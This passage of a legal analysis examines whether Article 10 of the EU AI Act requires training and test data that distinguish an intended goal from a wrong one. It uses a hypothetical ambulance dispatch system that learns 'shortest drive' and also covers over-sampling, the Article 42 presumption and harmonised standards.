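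No court or authority appears to have ruled on this question, and Article 10 will not apply until December 2027. Legal scholarship on the article deals mainly with discrimination. The arguments about separating cases are therefore inferences from the article's wording, except where a source is cited.

### Wording that favours a demanding interpretation

Paragraph 2(d) requires providers to formulate assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The ambulance service would write down that each label represents the hospital that could have treated the patient soonest. If it then looked for evidence of this, it would notice that the data fit "shortest drive" equally well.

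But point (d) only requires providers to state their assumptions, and published work does not read much more into it. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the risks behind the Act's high-risk requirements and connects point (d) with "insufficiently representative data". *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), a study of the Act's non-discrimination rules, also treats it as a provision about representativeness.

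Paragraph 2(h) best supports the demanding interpretation. It requires providers to identify data gaps "that prevent compliance with this Regulation", which means the whole Act, not only Article 10. Article 15 will require an appropriate level of accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) quotes the European Commission's explanation that accuracy here means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". A dispatch system that sends patients to an overwhelmed hospital does not perform its task. If it does so because the records contain no surge calls, their absence is arguably a gap that prevents compliance, and the service must identify it.

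This argument works only if the failure is serious enough to breach another duty. Point (h) also covers only identifying gaps and how they "can be addressed", so an obligation to fill them would have to come from paragraph 3 or another article. Schnitzer and colleagues list 40 risk sources and trace none of them specifically to point (h).

Paragraph 3 requires data to be "complete in view of the intended purpose". This could mean that no record is missing and no field is blank, or that the data cover all the conditions in which people will use the system. If the service intends to use the system all year, records without a surge could be complete in the first sense but not in the second. The phrase "intended purpose" fits the second sense somewhat better, since the purpose determines which conditions matter.

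The phrase "to the best extent possible" excuses providers who cannot get the data, but still requires effort from those who can. The ambulance service could edit its own records or borrow surge calls from another region, so it would struggle to argue that covering surges was impossible. Recital 68, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, supports looking beyond a provider's own files, since it states that providers should be able to access and use high-quality data sets.

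Paragraph 4 requires data to take into account what is particular to the "behavioural or functional setting". A dispatch system works within a network of hospitals whose waiting times rise and fall together with demand, so records from a period of steady waiting times arguably do not reflect how that network functions. But "particular to" suggests features that distinguish one setting from others, such as mountain roads. Hospitals everywhere are sometimes overwhelmed, so the phrase may not cover surges in demand.

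### Wording that favours a narrow interpretation

Article 10's qualifiers weaken the case that it requires data that separate the goals. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes "sufficiently representative", in the European Parliament's negotiated version of the Act, as an attempt to limit the duty's scope, and finds that the phrase creates legal uncertainty. If one in 10,000 emergency calls is a surge call, the ambulance service could argue that records without surge calls are sufficiently representative.

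The provider declares the intended purpose, so the ambulance service could also specify that dispatchers must take over whenever a hospital is overwhelmed. Surge calls would then fall outside the intended purpose. This could be a sensible precaution if dispatchers follow it, but a service that has not thought of surges would not include that instruction.

A deeper difficulty for the demanding interpretation is that every criterion in paragraphs 3 and 4 compares the data with the world or with the system's intended purpose. Whether the data separate two goals depends instead on whether those goals would produce different behaviour in the recorded situations. An inspector could find that the ambulance records match the region's emergencies in every respect without ever considering the goal "shortest drive".

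Paragraph 2(f)'s duty to look for bias might fill this gap. Meding points out that the Act does not define bias, and he uses a European Commission definition from 2021, "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". Sending every patient to the nearest hospital during a surge would meet the "systematic and repeatable" part of that definition.

Suppose the people living near hospital A are mostly from an ethnic minority. The wrong goal would then delay that group's treatment more than other people's, and the missing surge calls could be a bias leading to discrimination. Even if the patients near hospital A are no different from anyone else, the service could still have a duty, because point (f) also covers biases likely to affect people's health and safety. In a recital to the 2026 Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe bias correction as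 protecting people from adverse effects "including discrimination", which supports reading the duty as broader than discrimination.

It is less clear that missing surge calls are a bias at all. If no surge occurred in the five years, the records are accurate. Meding thinks lawmakers probably had in mind a technical idea of bias focused on the diversity of training data, which slightly supports the demanding interpretation. But he also reads point (f) as covering only the data that go into a system. He adds that a provider would have to know which biases are likely to cause harm, even though the outputs of larger models are very hard to predict. He thinks the Act tends to overlook sources of bias outside the data, such as design choices in the algorithms. The inductive bias that determines which of two goals a system learns depends partly on such choices.

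Scholars mostly treat these provisions as rules about fairness and data quality. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that, for providers of high-risk systems, the data governance requirements are the binding rules in the Act that address equity most directly. Schnitzer and colleagues divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and had four people classify each one. Only 27 directly addressed a risk specific to AI, including 11 in Article 10. The other 60 concerned processes or documents. They conclude that these requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift or emergent behaviour, although established lists of AI risks usually include both.

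Their classification is not a legal opinion. All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements address AI-specific risks. Schnitzer and colleagues stress that their list is a minimum, because Article 9 requires providers to manage all known and foreseeable risks, including those no other article mentions.

The demanding interpretation seems right about conditions that a provider can foresee. Ambulance services know that hospitals are sometimes overwhelmed, so a service that intends to use its system all year cannot easily call its data complete if the data leave out those periods. The narrow interpretation is more convincing for wrong goals that nobody suspects, since nothing in the text requires a provider to search for them.

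Even the most demanding plausible interpretation of Article 10 does not specify what share of the training data must separate the goals. Twenty surge calls in 200,000 might be enough to make the data "complete", but some of the maze agents needed separating cases in about 10% of their training levels. A provider could therefore satisfy that interpretation and still train a system that pursues the wrong goal.

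### Over-sampling and the word "representative"

If the service raises surge calls from one in 10,000 to 10% of its training data, they become 1,000 times as common there as in reality. Whether the data are still representative depends on what "representative" means. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) finds that the term has no single precise meaning. Some people use it to mean a proportionate match between a sample and a population, and others use it to mean coverage or inclusiveness.

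Engineers who certify safety-critical systems have used the proportionate meaning. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines a representative sample as one that contains the population's key characteristics in similar proportions. Over-sampling surge calls makes the training data less representative by this definition, but more representative if the word means that the data cover the relevant conditions.

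Three features of Article 10 suggest that over-sampling is lawful. The data need only be "sufficiently" representative, and only in view of the intended purpose, so it is easy to defend departing from real proportions when this makes the system serve its purpose better. Paragraph 2(g) requires providers to mitigate biases, which often means changing the proportions in the data. The last sentence of paragraph 3 allows data sets to have the required characteristics individually or in combination.

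The last of these rules helps but does not settle the matter. Suppose the service keeps its 200,000 real calls, none from a surge, and adds 22,000 simulated surge calls. Neither set has to be representative by itself, so the simulated set can contain only surge calls and the real set can contain none. But the combined data still has to be representative, and an inspector could object that surges make up about 10% of it. The argument for over-sampling therefore still depends on the broader meaning of "representative".

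The sentence might also allow a combination of training, validation and testing sets, since paragraph 3 covers all three. A provider could then train on 5,000 young patients, test on 5,000 elderly ones and claim that the two sets together represent its patients. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, so it is more sensible to read the sentence as allowing only combinations of data sets used for the same purpose.

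A provider worried about proportions could leave them alone and change how much each record counts in training. If 20 of its 200,000 records are surge calls, it could give each one about 1,100 times the weight of an ordinary call. Surges would then have 10% of the total weight, while the data set would still match reality. Article 10 regulates data sets, and nothing in it expressly limits how much weight training gives to each record. As with the bird photographs, however, extra weight adds no variety.

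Regret-based methods fit Article 10 less well because they build stores of difficult levels that are deliberately unrepresentative and change throughout training. It is unclear whether an authority would apply the quality criteria to each version of the store, to the process that generates it, or only to the original data.

Article 10 therefore allows over-sampling but may discourage it in practice. A provider can easily present a table showing that its data match the region's patients, but would have to justify a mismatch. The proportions of rare events are also hard to establish. A service that has had one surge in ten years has only a rough idea of how common surges are, and the white paper points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

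Artificial calls can also teach a system the wrong cue. If the simulator rounds driving times to whole minutes and the real records do not, a system could learn that whole minutes mean "choose hospital B", much as the X-ray models relied on signs of which hospital an image came from. The system would then handle every simulated surge correctly and fail in a real one. An inspector could therefore reasonably ask why a provider added artificial calls and how it checked them.

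### Test data with the same gaps

Testing can miss a system that has learned the wrong goal. Paragraph 3 sets the same criteria for training, validation and testing data, and developers usually obtain all three by dividing one collection of records. If that collection contains no cases that separate the goals, the testing data will not contain any either.

Suppose the ambulance service uses 160,000 of its calls for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the most common way to obtain a test set is stratified sampling, which keeps chosen proportions, such as the share of patients who are female or ill, the same in each part. This makes the test set a better copy of the whole collection, including its gaps. A system that always chooses the shortest drive does as well on the 20,000 test calls as a system with the intended goal.

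Statistical estimates of uncertainty do not reveal the problem either. Developers often use bootstrapping, in which they repeatedly draw new test sets at random from the existing one and see how much the score varies. If the dispatch system gets 400 of the 20,000 test calls wrong, its accuracy is 98%, and bootstrapping would give a range of roughly 97.8% to 98.2%. This range is narrow because the test set is large, but it does not show how the system would perform in a surge, because redrawing the same calls cannot produce one.

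Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that test scores indicate how a system will perform in use only if the test data represent the conditions of use. That is right for average performance, but their own example shows that an average can hide a failure. A skin cancer detector that always answers "no melanoma" could be about 99.8% accurate on the general population, because melanoma is so rare. Developers can expose this failure by reporting separately how many of the melanomas the detector finds.

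The ambulance service could do the same for surges. Suppose it creates 200 surge calls and adds them to the test set. A system that follows the shortest drive gets all 200 wrong. Its overall accuracy falls from 98% to about 97%, which might not worry anyone, but its accuracy on surge calls is 0%. Testing needs far fewer separating cases than training does, if developers report the results on those cases separately.

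The Act does not require this kind of report. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give a system's accuracy for specific persons or groups, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find no explicit requirement to report different performance measures separately. They suggest that the same reasoning may apply to those measures. It would also apply to situations such as surges, although their argument does not go that far.

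A study of discrimination shows why it matters that test data don't share the faults of the training data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training and validation data in seven data sets. In some versions they removed a disadvantaged group entirely, but kept it in the test data so that they could measure the effect reliably. If they had removed the group from the test data too, they could not have detected any harm to it.

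They also found that under-representation did less damage than people commonly assume, and that biased labels combined with features that reveal a protected characteristic could do much more. Although the study concerns fairness between groups rather than goals, it is another reason to doubt that a count of who appears in the data is a good guide to what a system will learn.

A provider can avoid the shared gap by describing the conditions of use before looking at its records. The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025), a proposed form of documentation, calls for a description of the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a model should work well. Developers then look for parts of this domain that the training data do not cover and design stress tests from them. The card presents this as a way to document matters under Article 10(2) to (4), among other provisions. Suppose the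 ambulance service decides that its system must cope with waits of up to three hours and then sees that the longest wait in its records is 15 minutes. It would know to test longer waits without having thought of "shortest drive".

### The presumption in Article 42

Article 42(1) could slightly discourage data that separate the goals, because it presumes that a system complies with Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data "reflecting" the setting in which people will use it. The European Commission's online *Article 42*, which includes the 2026 amendments, does not mark this paragraph as changed. The Omnibus only added a paragraph on cybersecurity to Article 42.

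The presumption is nearly circular, because paragraph 4 already requires data that take the setting into account. Its main effect is probably to shift the burden of proof. A provider that shows where its data came from need not prove anything more about the setting, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why.

The presumption is a problem for separating cases because it covers systems both trained and tested on data from the setting. The easiest way to qualify is to collect local records and split them into training and test sets, which gives both sets the same gaps. The ambulance service could claim the presumption for its five years of local calls without further argument. If it added simulated surges or records from another region, it would have to argue that the combined data still reflect its setting. It could make that argument well, since a real hospital network has surges.

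The presumption's harm is limited because it covers only paragraph 4. A provider that benefits from it must still have complete and sufficiently representative data under paragraph 3, identify data gaps under paragraph 2(h), and meet the duties on risk management and robustness in Articles 9 and 15. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, a law firm's copy of the recital that explains the presumption, describes its scope more loosely, as "the relevant measure" under the data governance requirement. It also says the presumption applies without prejudice to harmonised standards, which may prove more important.

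### What harmonised standards could add

The standard on data, prEN 18284, could turn the vague criteria of Article 10 into specific tasks. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, expects the standards to require data measures "specifically tailored" to the risks that providers identify in their risk management. This would be a way for the law to require separating cases. If the ambulance service lists "patients sent to an overwhelmed hospital" as a risk, the standard could require it to show that its data address that risk. The Joint Research Centre also expects standards to specify what evidence providers need to justify their choice of data quality metrics.

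According to DIN, the draft also covers validation and test data, so the choice of metrics will matter there too. Over-sampling surge calls would count against a dataset if the metric measures how closely the data match real proportions, but in its favour if the metric measures how much of the intended range of conditions the data cover. Davenport's 2025 outline of the draft included sections on removing bias from data and from labels, which suggests that its drafters accepted some departure from raw proportions. The outline did not mention goals or separating cases.

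Standards also have limits. Meding notes that standards committees must stay within the legal text, though he accepts that they may sometimes go further. He also warns that fairness standards can create a false sense of safety. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to focus on procedures and leave difficult judgments, such as which errors matter most, to providers and eventually enforcement agencies. In their April 2026 paper, they found no adopted standards, guidelines or case law that clarify the accuracy requirement.

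A weak data standard could do harm, because following it brings a presumption of conformity. If the standard does not require providers to look for cases that separate the goals, a provider could leave them out and still follow the standard, which would make it harder for an authority to object. Standards are voluntary, however, and providers remain responsible for meeting the legal requirements.

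### The dispatch system's path through the duties

The table shows how each duty applies to the hypothetical ambulance service, assuming its staff are careful and honest but have not considered that the system might learn the goal "shortest drive".

| Provision | What the service would document or find | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) Design choices | The system receives driving and waiting times, and earns a point for each choice that matches the label | A system that ignores waiting times earns the same points |
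| 2(b) Origin | Five years of local calls, first collected to monitor response times | None of the calls came from a surge |
| 2(c) Preparation | How staff worked out the labels, and 2,000 labels that were wrong because crews logged times late | The corrected labels fit both goals |
| 2(d) Assumptions | Each label names the hospital that could have treated the patient soonest | Each label also names the hospital with the shortest drive |
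| 2(e) Quantity and suitability | 200,000 calls, with totals for each district and season | More calls of the same kind would not help |
| 2(f) and (g) Bias | Too few patients over 75, which the service corrects with a second data set | The wrong goal harms patients of every age |
| 2(h) Gaps | No floods, and few calls from mountain villages | Conditions that none of the staff think of |
| 3 Quality criteria | Tables that match the region's patients and emergencies | A perfect match leaves the goal undecided |
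| 4 Setting | Snow on mountain roads, local ways of describing symptoms, the dispatcher's role | What happens when a hospital is full |

This work would have improved the service's system. The service would have found bad labels, too few elderly patients and missing flood cases, any of which could have hurt someone. But it could have completed every row without learning that its data fit two different goals.

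Some of the documents would contain clues, because Annex IV requires the service to describe its validation and testing data and their main characteristics. If the description states that waits at hospital A ranged from 5 to 15 minutes, an experienced dispatcher would see at once that something was missing. But the service assesses its own conformity. According to Recital 67 of the EU AI Act, providers may, but do not have to, use third parties that offer certified compliance services, including verification of their data and testing practices.

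The service could also find the problem by testing a few simpler rules against the labels when it writes down, under point (d), that they represent the quickest treatment. The rule "choose the shortest drive" would match every label. This should be a warning, since the service knows that its goal is the quickest treatment, not the shortest drive. Article 10 does not require this test, and the test works only for rules that somebody thinks of trying.

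Suppose a dispatcher does notice the short waits. The service would then list surges as a gap under point (h), simulate 22,000 surge calls for training and borrow a few hundred real ones from another region for testing. It would record its reasons for departing from the region's real proportions in the same file. On the interpretation above, this would comply with Article 10 and protect better than the faithful sample the service started with.

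Even then, the service would be unprepared for a day when hospital A has no CT scanner. A patient with a suspected stroke would go to hospital A, wait for a scan it couldn't perform, and then travel to hospital B.

If either failure harmed a patient, an authority would have an easier case over the surge. It could argue that ambulance services know about surges, that data were available elsewhere and that the service's records were therefore incomplete for a system intended for use all year. The service would reply that its data were sufficiently representative and came from the right setting. The outcome would be uncertain, but a service that had never considered surges would be in a weaker position than one that had documented why it left them out.

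An authority would find it harder to treat the scanner as a fault in the data, because every record could be correct, typical of the region and complete in the fields the service had chosen. It could criticise the choice of fields under point (a) or question the assumptions under point (d). It might do better to rely on Articles 9 and 15, which concern the system's risks and performance and not only its data.
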